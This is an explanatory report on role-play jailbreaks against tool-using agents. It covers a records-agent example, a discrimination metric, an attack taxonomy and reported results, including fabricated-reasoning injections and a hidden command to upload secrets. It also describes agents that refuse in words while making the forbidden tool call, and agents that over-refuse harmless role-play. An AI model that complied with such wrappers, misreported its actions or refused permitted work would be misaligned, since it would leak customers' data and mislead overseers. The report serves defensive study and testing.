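# Semantic blindness in language-model agents: role-play prompts that pass for legitimate commands

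## What semantic blindness means and how to recognise it

Semantic blindness is an informal name for a weakness in some AI agents. An agent with this weakness refuses a forbidden request when someone states it plainly, but carries out the same request when it is part of a role-play. The agent normally treats permitted and forbidden requests differently, but during role-play it does so much less or not at all.

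### Agents, and why they refuse

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. On its own, the model only outputs text. An agent connects it to tools, so that some of its outputs trigger a database query, an email or the deletion of a file. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that "AI agent" has no settled definition and offers a working description based on the use of external tools. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that an agent works in a loop. It acts, reads the result and adjusts its next step, whereas a standalone model answers a query in one pass.

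Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of that loop as a formula:

a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here f is the model, p is the user's request, Tr_{t−1} is the record of actions and results so far, and M_t is the agent's memory, which includes its developer's standing instructions. The model samples its next action, a_t, from a probability distribution that depends on all of these, so the same request can lead to different actions on different tries. The developer's rules and the user's request both enter the formula as inputs that shift the odds of the next action, and nothing in the formula lets a rule veto that action.

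A model that has only learned to continue text will continue nearly anything, so developers add safety training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. When a request asks for help with a weapon, the preferred answer is a refusal. Siu and colleagues describe the result as a boundary around the set of objectives that the agent may pursue, though training only approximates the ideal boundary. The approximation also seems to get worse in agents, since Shahriar and colleagues report that refusal training does not reliably carry over once a model has tools, memory and autonomy.

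Safety training deals with broad categories of harm, and a model's developer cannot know the rules of every company that will use it. A shop that restricts who may see an invoice has to tell the model so itself, usually in written instructions. Here, *policy* means whatever the developer or the deploying organisation says the agent may and may not do. A *violating request* is one the agent cannot fulfil without breaking the policy, however the user words it.

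### Conversation roles and personas

An agent reads text from several sources. System text comes from the developer or the deploying organisation and contains the standing instructions. User text comes from the person making requests. Tool text comes from a web page, a file or a database, and assistant text is the model's own earlier output. Software joins these pieces into one sequence and puts markers around each to label its source. These labels are called *conversation roles*.

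Developers train models to rank instructions by these labels, a ranking called the *instruction hierarchy*. System text outranks user text, and user text outranks tool text. Siu and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose system text forbids it to reveal the company's pricing algorithms. If a customer tells it to ignore that instruction and explain the pricing, the agent should decline even though the customer is genuine, because system text ranks higher. The model learns this ranking from examples, much as it learns to refuse, so even a well-trained model may not always follow it.

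The word "role" has a different meaning in "role-play", where it refers to a *persona*, the character or job that a prompt asks the model to adopt, such as a pirate, a tutor or a head of department. A user who asks an agent to play a head of department gives it a persona but doesn't change the conversation roles, so the text still comes from the user and has a user's rank.

Role-play itself is ordinary. Some developers train models for it, and people use it for games, language practice and fiction. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) treats it as the normal condition of any chatbot. A model continues text in a way that is plausible given its training data. Because the opening text describes a dialogue agent, the model produces what such a character would say next, and later text in the conversation can extend or overwrite that description. The paper offers this picture as a way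 to talk about chatbots without crediting them with human minds. If this picture is roughly right, a user who asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain is editing a character description that was there from the start.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, and role-play is one known way to build one. The attacker surrounds the request with a *role-play wrapper*, which is text that assigns a persona or scenario and specifies how to answer within it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) contains a written rule against a blatant version, in which the user tells the assistant to disregard its guidelines, sets up a fictional mode with no restrictions, and then asks for content the assistant would normally refuse.

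Other wrappers give the agent a role whose holder would be allowed to do the forbidden thing, without mentioning guidelines. Read literally, the rule in *Self-Evolving Defense* would not cover such a story, because it applies only to users who tell the assistant to disregard its guidelines. This kind of wrapper is more interesting here because it looks like a legitimate command.

### Where the phrase comes from

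No paper seems to define "semantic blindness" for role-play attacks, and nobody seems to have a claim to coining the phrase in that sense. It is a descriptive label rather than an established term, and searches for it will mostly return unrelated results.

The oldest sense of the term comes from psychology. In *Semantic blindness*, Mackay and Miller (1994) had fluent bilinguals read rapidly presented sentences that mixed Spanish and English. Readers tended to miss a word when its meaning had just appeared, even in the other language ("gusta", then "like"). This effect concerns repetition under time pressure and is unrelated to policies or requests.

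A recent engineering use of the term is easier to confuse with the present one, because it also concerns language models. In *Semantic Blindness*, a conference talk, Singh and Levstik (2026) describe giving a model half a million nearly identical sensor names from a data centre. The model mixed up the names, listed equipment that did not exist and left out equipment that did. Their old system answered about 80% of test questions correctly at a site with 64 graphics processors and about 30% at one with 460,000. The problem was look-up at scale, no attacker was involved, and they fixed it by moving the search into ordinary code.

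The closest concept to semantic blindness is "consequence-blindness", a term that Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) coin in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* for models that attackers can easily jailbreak, or that refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. Their benchmark varies whether the risk suggested by a text's wording matches the risk of its outcome, and mainstream models consistently failed to distinguish the two. Consequence-blindness is broader than semantic blindness because it covers any misleading wording, not only role-play. It counts both refusing harmless requests and assisting harmful ones as symptoms, as does the definition below. However, Wu and colleagues use "semantic risk" to mean the risk that the wording suggests, so a model that reacts only to that risk is, if anything, too attentive to semantics in their sense. In "semantic blindness", "semantic" has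 to refer to what a request actually asks for.

### Four requests to one agent

Suppose a company deploys an agent to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The agent has a tool that looks up any customer's record and another that sends messages. Its policy, written in the system text, releases a record only to the verified customer whom the record describes. One customer has logged in, and the login system has confirmed who she is. She could send any of these:

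| | Plain | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | She asks for her own invoice. | She asks for her own invoice and wants the answer in the voice of a ship's captain. |
| **Violating** | She asks for another customer's address. | She asks for that address within a story in which the agent plays a supervisor entitled to release it. |

The agent should carry out both requests in the top row and neither in the bottom row. This depends on the customer's permissions, however sinister or innocent a request sounds. Siu and colleagues describe permissions as a graph, a list of who may reach what. Here the list links the customer only to her own record. It links the agent to every record, because the agent has to serve everybody, so looking up the stranger's address will technically succeed if the agent tries it. Telling a story doesn't change the list. A real supervisor, logged in as one, might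 well have permission to see the address, but a customer who writes a supervisor into a scene still has only a customer's permissions.

This makes the example more clear-cut than most questions of harm. Anyone can tell whether a request violates the policy by checking who is asking and whose record it is, without interpreting the prompt. Siu and colleagues make the general point with an instruction to delete a numbered file. Whether that instruction is routine cleanup or destructive depends only on the context.

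Role-play is also riskier when the model has tools. A chatbot with no database, asked to play the supervisor, can only make up an address, which harms no one. The agent can fetch the real address, and disclosing it is a leak even if it happens within a story. A request therefore counts as "carried out" only if the real record reached the customer. An agent that stays in character and says it has released the file, but never accesses the database, doesn't meet this definition.

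### Measuring the loss of discrimination

For each presentation, plain or role-play, define discrimination as

D = P(carried out | benign) − P(carried out | violating)

The first term is the probability that the agent carries out the benign request, and the second is the same for the violating one. A tester estimates both by making many attempts. D is 1 for an agent that always serves the permitted request and never the forbidden one, and 0 for an agent that treats the two alike. (It can go negative, for an agent that prefers forbidden requests, but that would be a strange agent.)

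Semantic blindness is a large fall in D from the plain presentation to the role-play one. A little rearranging splits the fall into two parts:

D(plain) − D(role-play) = [fall in benign requests carried out] + [rise in violating requests carried out]

The split matters because quite different agents can show a similar fall. The figures below are invented to illustrate patterns a tester might see.

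| Agent | Benign, plain | Violating, plain | Benign, role-play | Violating, role-play | D, plain | D, role-play | Fall in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Compliant in role-play | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Refuses all role-play | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Talks instead of acting | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
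| Never enforces the policy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The usual concern is the agent that is compliant in role-play. It protects the address well until it is given the supervisor story, and then reveals the address nine times in ten. Almost all of its drop in D comes from the rise in violations.

An agent that refuses all role-play would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks, since it never releases the address in a story. But it also refuses to read a customer her own invoice in a captain's voice. A crude filter that blocks any message containing the word "pretend" would score about as well, though it responds only to the framing and cannot tell a permitted request from a forbidden one. The set therefore has to include the benign role-play request, so that a tester can distinguish an agent that sorts requests correctly in role-play from one that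 refuses them all. By the definition, the agent that always refuses has lost its discrimination too. Its failure is over-refusal, which frustrates some customers but leaks nothing. A tester should always report the two probabilities next to D, to show whether an agent over-refuses or leaks.

An agent that talks instead of acting needs a different diagnosis. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) looks at agents that have both a persona and tools, and finds that they often speak in character before calling the right function, or never call it. Of 13 sampled turns, 6 lacked a necessary tool call and 5 clearly showed the agent chatting first. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is plausible. An agent playing a captain may greet the customer and talk about the weather at sea without handling the invoice. D then falls, even though no safety rule was involved. The agent is not semantically blind, because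 it still treats the two requests very differently when it does act. The tester therefore has to check whether the benign request failed because the agent refused it or because the agent chatted instead of acting.

Finally, the agent that never enforces the policy shows why the set also needs plain requests. It gives out addresses in a story, which on its own would look like a successful role-play attack, but it also gives them to anybody who asks. Role-play did not cause this failure, because the agent never distinguished legitimate requests from illegitimate ones, which is a bigger problem than vulnerability to role-play. Shahriar and colleagues report that some models do comply with many malicious agent requests before anyone tries a jailbreak.

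There is no agreed threshold for a large fall in D, and for a records agent D is probably the wrong measure to base one on. If role-play raises the violating rate from 0.02 to 0.07, D barely moves, but an attacker who can try twenty times will on average get the address at least once. D measures whether the agent still tells requests apart, but whether it is safe to deploy depends much more on the violating rate and on how many tries an attacker gets.

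The four requests also need tightening to serve as a strict test. The two role-play requests differ not only in whether the policy allows them, but also in the information requested (an invoice or an address) and the persona (a ship's captain or a supervisor). *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) sets a better standard. It pairs each harmful request with a benign one that has the same topic, form and type of output, and changes only the harmful objective. For the records agent, that would mean requesting the customer's own address and the stranger's, each once with the captain persona and once with the supervisor story. If the agent refused to disclose the stranger's address in the captain version but disclosed it in the supervisor version, the problem would be the authority claimed in the story, not the role-play itself.

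### Two readings of the same failure

D comes entirely from what the agent does. It cannot show what went on inside the model, and there are two quite different possibilities.

One is *recognition failure*, in which the model does not internally distinguish the violating request from a benign one. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state, that determine its output. In a recognition failure, the story about the supervisor leaves the model in a state that does not distinguish "send a stranger's address" from an ordinary request, so nothing in that state leads it to refuse.

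The other is *action failure*, in which the model distinguishes the two requests but does not act on the distinction. A researcher who inspected the model's internal state could tell that the request is forbidden, but the agent would still send the address.

Failing to recognise harm and recognising it without refusing both produce the same row in the table, an agent that complies in role-play, and further requests and replies can't conclusively show which has happened. That takes measurements inside the model, which is how *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* can test recognition of harm and refusal separately. The answer may differ between models and wrappers, and because internal distinctions come in degrees, a weakened signal could leave a model somewhere between the two. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Training on more examples of violating stories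 might teach a model to recognise them, but if it already does, the effort should go into making that signal govern the tool call. The word "blindness" unfortunately suggests a recognition failure, but the definition covers the fall in D whatever its cause.

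## How to tell a role-play jailbreak from other attacks

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt-based attack, so the attacker only writes text for the agent to process and has no access to the model's weights or the company's servers. The jailbreak is an attempt that may exploit semantic blindness, which is a weakness in the agent. An agent can have this weakness before anyone attacks it, and a role-play jailbreak can fail against an agent that lacks it. A customer could also expose the weakness by accident if she is playing a game with the agent and the story calls for a real record.

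If a company finds a leaked address in its logs, next to a story about a supervisor, it still has to work out what kind of attack took place. The kind of attack affects whether the company needs to change the model's training, the written policy or the agent's access to records.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Many people use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) use both terms for malicious text that makes a model depart from its developer's intent. In their example, a developer builds a tool that translates English into Spanish, and a user asks for a Hindi translation. If the model answers in Hindi instead of translating the request itself into Spanish, they count it as jailbroken, even though the answer is harmless.

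Siu and colleagues separate the two by what the prompt asks for. They write O for the set of objectives that the agent may pursue at all, and o_0 = H_p(p) for the objective of the user's prompt p, where H_p is a function that extracts an objective from a text. Two more functions return 1 for yes and 0 for no. H_Tr asks whether the agent's record of actions so far serves a given objective, and H_a asks the same of a single action. With S_auth for the sources that the system has authenticated and R for the list of permissions, they define four attacks:

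- **Jailbreak:** o_0 ∉ O. The user wants something that the agent should refuse in every context. Their example is a verified researcher who asks a biology agent how to weaponise anthrax.
- **Direct prompt injection:** H_Tr(Tr_{t−1}, o_system) = 0, because the user's objective conflicts with o_system, the objective that the developer's instructions set. The objective itself is permissible. In the pricing example, an internal auditor might properly receive the explanation that a customer may not have.
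- **Indirect prompt injection:** the agent follows an instruction from a source outside S_auth, and H_a(a_t, Tr_{t−1}, o_0) = 0. Both conditions have to hold. A recipe website that gives an oven temperature is an unauthenticated source too, but following it serves the user who asked for dinner.
- **Confused deputy:** (user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R. The user has no permission to reach a resource, and the agent reaches it for her with its own permissions.

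Suppose a logged-in customer asks for a stranger's address in a story where the agent plays a supervisor. Releasing an address to somebody entitled to it is a normal part of the agent's work, so the objective lies inside O. The system text forbids releasing it to her, which makes the prompt a direct prompt injection. It is also a confused deputy attack, since the agent can open the stranger's record and she can't. If she keeps the supervisor role but asks for weapon instructions instead, the prompt is a jailbreak. If her story calls for the address and then for a threatening letter to the person who lives there, the prompt is both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak, assuming that the model's safety training rules out threats.

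Siu and colleagues point out that an agent can be secure against jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct prompt injection. This is the framework's main practical lesson for the records agent. Even if the agent does well at refusing requests for weapons and malware, it may still break a company rule when a prompt uses a story to justify doing so.

The framework fits role-play imperfectly in a few places. Siu and colleagues describe direct prompt injection as a user explicitly asking the agent to rank her instructions above the developer's. The supervisor story satisfies their formula for direct prompt injection but doesn't match this description, because it contains no such request. They also classify a confused deputy as a failure of source authorisation, but their formula for source authorisation requires only that the source be authenticated, and the customer is authenticated. The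 leak instead violates data isolation, another condition in their framework, which requires permission for every flow of information from one party to another.

The boundary of O is also unclear. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why safety training fails, includes leaking personal information among the behaviours that developers may train a model to avoid. If the developer has trained the model this way, asking for the address attacks the safety training as well as the company's policy. A tester can check this roughly by removing the company's instructions and making the request plainly. If the model still refuses, its safety training probably covers the request.

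Damianakis and Psounis (2026) draw the boundary differently in *SoK*, a taxonomy of prompt injections. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. Under these definitions the categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A harmful story sent to a model with no instructions is only a jailbreak, because there is nothing to override. The same story sent to an agent told to discuss only accounts could be both. Whichever vocabulary they use, someone investigating an incident needs to know whether the prompt got past the model's safety training, the company's policy or both.

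H_p is also hard to apply to role-play because a prompt's objective can be read in more than one way. Siu and colleagues call their functions oracles, meaning that they specify what a perfect check would need to know without claiming that anybody can compute it. The objective of the supervisor prompt could be "continue a story" or "send me this address". Since the agent has a tool that returns the real address, the second reading has to count, however the user words the prompt. An agent that settles on "continue a story" will find the objective permitted and go ahead, which would be a recognition failure.

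### Token-level and semantic attacks

Attacks also differ in how the attacker builds the text. Some attackers run an automated search for a string of *tokens* (the small pieces in which a model processes text) that makes the model comply when added to the end of a forbidden request. The best-known method, GCG, uses the model's gradients to guide the search. Its strings mostly look like gibberish, whereas a role-play attacker writes ordinary sentences.

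Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give a two-part test. They call a jailbreak *semantic* if it is fluent text of ordinary perplexity, and if no short piece of it exists whose removal would disarm it. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a reference language model, averaged over its tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the reference model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Alon and Kamfonas, cited by Pratap and colleagues, found a perplexity above 1,000 for nearly 90% of GCG strings. The supervisor story would score about as low as any other customer's message, so it easily passes the first part.

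The second part of the test is hard to apply. If a tester deletes the one sentence that makes the agent a supervisor, a plain request for the address remains, and the agent refuses it. In a sense, then, the attack did depend on one short piece of text. Pratap and colleagues seem to mean something narrower, a foreign string whose deletion leaves the attacker's request exposed to a filter. Their deletion experiment cut text only from the ends of prompts, so it could not have found a removable sentence at the beginning, where a persona usually appears. It is probably safest to use the test to ask whether the suspicious text means anything. A GCG suffix adds nothing to what the user is asking for, but the supervisor is part of the story, and harmless stories can include supervisors too.

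Pratap and colleagues also count two automated methods, PAIR and AutoDAN, as token-level attacks. In PAIR, one language model keeps prompting another until it complies, which seems likely to produce fluent text. Damianakis and Psounis have a better rule, which is to classify the text itself regardless of how the attacker found it. Under this rule, software can write a semantic attack and a person can paste in a token-level one.

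A single prompt may combine several methods. Pratap and colleagues annotate a role-play prompt from their collection that contains a ban on warnings and a strict answer format as well as a story with expert characters. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* similarly divides role-play prompts into persona context, scenario framing and suffix instructions. If such a prompt succeeds, something other than the story may be responsible. An attacker can also spread the request over several messages, with the persona in the first and the address in the fourth, so no single message looks suspicious.

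Papers in this literature use the word "semantic" in different ways. Rao and colleagues use it for attacks that rely on the literal meaning of the prompt, such as a bare order to ignore earlier instructions. They classify role-play as a "pragmatic" technique, one that exploits meaning that depends on context.

### Four kinds of role-play framing

People use the word "role-play" for at least four different things. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) separates two of them within one family of jailbreaks: asking the model to act as somebody, and placing the request inside a story or joke. Damianakis and Psounis add a distinction that matters more for an agent. They classify giving the model a persona as *scenario framing*, because it changes the situation in which the model acts. They classify a person's claim to hold a role as *social engineering*, because the person offers a statement about the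 real world as a reason to comply. The four kinds below follow from these distinctions.

A user who tells the agent to be a supervisor is assigning it a persona. This is an instruction about how to behave, so the agent has no fact to verify. It can check whether the system text allows personas and whether the persona is supposed to change anybody's permissions, which by default it shouldn't. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, doesn't let persona role-play override higher-level instructions.

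In a fictional scenario, the user describes an imaginary office where everyone shares addresses freely. The agent has nothing to verify, since both sides know the office is invented, but it can check whether its next action would stay inside the fiction. A database query would not, and neither would a working recipe for something dangerous, which is just as usable when a character reads it aloud.

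**A false claim about who the user is.** The customer falsely says that she is a supervisor. This is a claim about the real world, which the agent can check against the login record if the developer's software passes that record to the model through system text or a tool the customer cannot write to. From the message alone, the agent cannot tell a real supervisor from a customer who writes like one.

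In a **false claim of permission**, the customer gives her real name and falsely says that a supervisor has approved the release. The login record confirms her identity but doesn't show whether the release was approved. To check that, the agent would need the list of permissions or a record of approvals. If the company keeps neither, the agent has no basis for believing her and should refuse or pass the question to staff.

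Checking a record can expose only the two false claims, because the persona and the fiction contain no claim about reality. Damianakis and Psounis accordingly list different defences for each type. For social engineering, they list verifying authority outside the prompt and training the model to be harder to persuade. For scenario framing, they list limiting personas and training the model to behave the same way whatever the frame. Connecting a company's agent to the staff directory therefore helps against customers who pretend to be supervisors, but does little against customers who ask the agent to role-play.

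An attacker can write any of the four in plain prose or put it behind a forged label, such as a line formatted to look like system text. Damianakis and Psounis call this forgery *structural spoofing*, and they classify a persona behind a fake system label as both role-play and structural spoofing. Forgery is in principle easier to catch, because the software that assembles the conversation can track where each piece of text came from.

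Tests of agents can also easily miss role-play. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks and found scenario framing in 13.6%. Four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate agent defences (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) had none. A vendor's good score on one of these is therefore no evidence that its agent resists role-play. The benchmark in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) is an exception. It covers six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and two of the seven attack scenarios in each field use an injected persona.

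Scenario framing was uncommon in real prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis found it in two of thirteen publicly disclosed incidents, and in 4% of a sample from a competition where people attacked an email assistant behind live defences. They deliberately left out collections of pure jailbreaks, so these figures don't show that role-play is rare in jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* lists it among the most used jailbreak approaches.

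### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The older literature sorts jailbreaks by why they work. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes in 2023, and later papers still use their terms.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to do several things, including continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. Training rewards following that harmless instruction, and a refusal would be an unlikely continuation after a cheerful agreement. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer 22% of the time. When they replaced the cheerful opening with a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%, which suggests that the agreement itself caused much of the effect.

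*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns language from far more varied text than its safety training covers. It may be able to carry out requests in a form it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could decode them, and it gave forbidden answers 34% of the time in the most effective version of the attack. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it mostly failed to understand the code.

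Wei and colleagues classify role-play as a case of competing objectives. The popular role-play prompts of 2023 gave detailed instructions for playing an unrestricted character and often dictated how the answer should start, so following the instructions conflicted with safety, much as it did with the cheerful opening. Pretexts seem to belong in this category too, since *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives claims of an educational or research purpose as its examples of competing objectives.

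The supervisor story is less obviously a case of competing objectives, because it doesn't forbid the model to refuse or dictate how its reply must begin. It might work because safety training rarely included stories in which the forbidden thing is somebody's ordinary job, which would be mismatched generalisation. Damianakis and Psounis's account of scenario framing also tends to support this explanation. They suggest that a model's safe behaviour depends on the assistant scenario in which developers trained it, and that a new scenario replaces that scenario.

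A 2023 result is relevant here but not decisive. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and Wei and colleagues report that every role-play attack failed against it. The strongest public role-play prompt produced forbidden answers from GPT-4 on 75% of requests and from Claude on none. If more training examples fixed the weakness, a lack of examples may have been the cause. However, Claude also refused a harmless control request inside the same role-plays, so it may have learned to refuse the frame. That would be over-refusal, as with the invented agent that refuses all role-play. Claude also remained vulnerable to other attacks, and at least one of the methods worked for each of the 32 requests.

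The position of a persona can matter as much as its wording. In the same study, one role-play prompt never succeeded against GPT-4 as a user message, but when Wei and colleagues placed it in the system text, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 53% of the requests. An ordinary customer cannot write system text, unless a company lets customers customise an agent's character and pastes their words into it.

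These models are long out of date, so the percentages can't be applied to current ones. The two causes are also still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says that researchers don't sufficiently understand why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks. Both causes probably contribute to role-play jailbreaks, in proportions that depend on the wrapper. A tester can get a rough indication of the mix by removing any dictated openings and bans on refusing from the prompt. If the story alone still works, competing objectives of the kind Wei and colleagues demonstrated are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

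### Classifying an incident

The following questions are for classifying a single incident. Each step that repeats the request needs to be run several times, on a test copy of the agent with invented records.

1. **Did the forbidden action happen?** Look at the log of tool calls and not only at the chat. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded agents that refused in words while they made the forbidden call.
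2. **Does the agent also comply when someone asks plainly?** If it does, role-play is not the cause.
3. **Which conversation role did the request come from?** If it arrived in a web page, file or other tool text and diverted the agent from the user's task, it is an indirect prompt injection, even if it tells a story.
4. **Could anybody properly have this request fulfilled?** If nobody could, it is a jailbreak. If some people could but the system text rules it out for this user, it is a direct prompt injection. Classify each request separately if the prompt makes several.
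5. **Did the agent use access that the user lacks?** If so, it is also a confused deputy, and tighter permissions would have stopped it whatever the prompt said.
6. **Does the prompt contain a meaningless string?** Remove it and try again. If the agent now refuses, the string probably carried the attack.
7. **Which framing mattered?** Remove the persona, the fiction, the identity claim and the permission claim one at a time. If one removal restores the refusal, the attack needed that part.

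Even if the answers point to semantic blindness, one incident can't show how far the agent's ability to tell attacks from legitimate commands has fallen. The table compares the four framings with other attacks. "Filter" means a program that checks text before it reaches the model. Pratap and colleagues found that such defences gave no consistent protection against semantic attacks, and the last column gives a possible reason.

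| Attack | What the attacker alters | Whose authority the attacker claims | What a filter can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level suffix | Adds a string from an automated search | Nobody's | Very high perplexity |
| Encoded request | Writes the request in a code such as Base64 | Nobody's | The code, and the request if the filter decodes it |
| Plain override | Orders the agent to ignore earlier instructions | The user's own, placed above the developer's | Familiar override phrases |
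| Forged structure | Imitates labels, earlier turns or tool results | The developer's, the system's or a tool's | Labels in places where they don't belong |
| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in a page, email or file | Often the user's | Instructions inside data, which may be harmless |
| Assigned persona | Changes who the agent is supposed to be | The character's | A persona, which harmless role-play also contains |
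| Fictional scenario | Changes the world in which the agent acts | A character's, or nobody's | An ordinary story |
| False identity | Misstates who the user is | That of the person she claims to be | A claim that needs checking against the login record |
| False permission | Misstates what the user may do | That of whoever supposedly approved it | A claim that needs checking against permissions or approvals |

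## Why a role-play prompt can pass for an authorised instruction

The supervisor story is no evidence that anyone approved releasing a stranger's address. An agent might still act on it, because a language model receives its orders as text, like everything else it reads, and has to infer from that text which parts carry authority.

### How text gains authority

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain that the markers dividing an agent's token sequence into conversation roles began as a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a prompt asking for the sum of one and one might produce another sum instead of an answer. Users found that if they wrote "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt, the model would continue with a reply. Developers later replaced these labels with special markers that their software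 inserts. The markers now serve other purposes too, including security, although nobody designed them for that.

In a language model, the marker that labels text as system or user is a few more tokens in the sequence, and it affects the answer through the same calculations as every other token. The model's tendency to put system text ahead of user text is therefore only learned, and other features of the text can strengthen or weaken it. An operating system, by contrast, keeps a file's permissions separate from its contents and checks them before it opens the file.

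Developers also use system text to assign personas. The standard system text for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT, and a company that deploys a model may add a name, a job and a manner of speaking. A sentence that gives the model an identity is therefore often a genuine instruction that should shape the rest of the conversation. Users may give such instructions too, like the customer who asks for a captain's voice.

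The customer who tells the agent that it is a supervisor writes the same kind of sentence, but the agent should adopt the supervisor's manner without the supervisor's powers. If the model's training mostly contained personas whose powers were real or didn't matter, it may never have learned to separate manner from powers. This last step is an inference from how developers build and train agents. The studies below test other parts of the process, but none uses a persona that a user assigns.

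An agent could make the mistake in two ways. It might think the company wrote the customer's sentence. Or it might know that the customer wrote it, but still act as if a customer's words could put the supervisor's powers into effect.

### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues studied mistakes about the source. They built *role probes*, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal state at each token and estimate which conversation role the text belongs to. If h_t is the internal state at token t, the probe gives a probability for each role r:

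P(r | h_t)

Their list adds a fifth role, reasoning, to the usual four because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers mark it separately. Training teaches a model to act on the conclusions of its own reasoning, so text in this role carries a lot of authority.

To train their probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of general text, mostly from the web, and put each passage inside the markers of every role in turn. The wording stayed the same, so the probe could learn only from the effect of the markers. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be of little use, because in those the marker and the style always match. User text, for example, has a user marker and also reads like a question.

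Ye and colleagues then ran a short conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. This fell to 83% when they removed every marker. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, it was 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%. The probe had learned only the effect of markers, yet it responded to style. Apparently the model's internal state represents "marked as reasoning" and "written like reasoning" in nearly the same way, and depends on style when the two conflict.

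A larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers, which imitates a command hidden in a web page. In four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76–88% that those messages came from the user, and at most 20% that they came from a tool.

To see whether this affects behaviour, they designed an attack that adds fabricated reasoning to a user message or a web page. The added text imitates the style of the target model's reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. These models complied with at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the fabricated reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models between 17% and 52%.

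The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones, such as a rule that depended on the user's clothing, 60%. The style of the passage had a much larger effect. When Ye and colleagues had another language model rewrite each fabricated passage in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the features typical of the target's reasoning, attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

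The probe readings changed in the same direction. On average, the fabricated passages scored 79% as reasoning, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. The rewritten passages scored 29%. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by this score, 9% succeeded in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

The attack also worked on agents. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of passwords and keys. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding fabricated reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%.

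Fabricated reasoning is a fairly unusual technique, and another of Ye and colleagues' agent experiments is more relevant to role-play. They kept the hidden command the same and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates stated that the command came from the user, and others named a different source or none. Templates that named the user made up 24% of the set, but all of the top 5% by the probe's user score. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the source that each template named. Simply stating where text came from could therefore shift how the model represented that text, and the model complied more often when the shift was larger.

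The evidence that role confusion causes these failures is good but indirect. The rewrites may have changed more than style, although the success of absurd arguments suggests that the rewrites did not work by making the argument less persuasive. Ye and colleagues did not directly alter the model's internal state to test whether compliance changed. Their probes also need access to a model's internals, so they cover only four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The attack worked on GPT-5, but the researchers could not check whether role confusion was the cause.

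### What role confusion explains about role-play

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, "role" means a conversation role, and Ye and colleagues did not test personas. The closest they come is an explicit speculation that the enthusiastic tone of a web page might carry over into an agent's own character.

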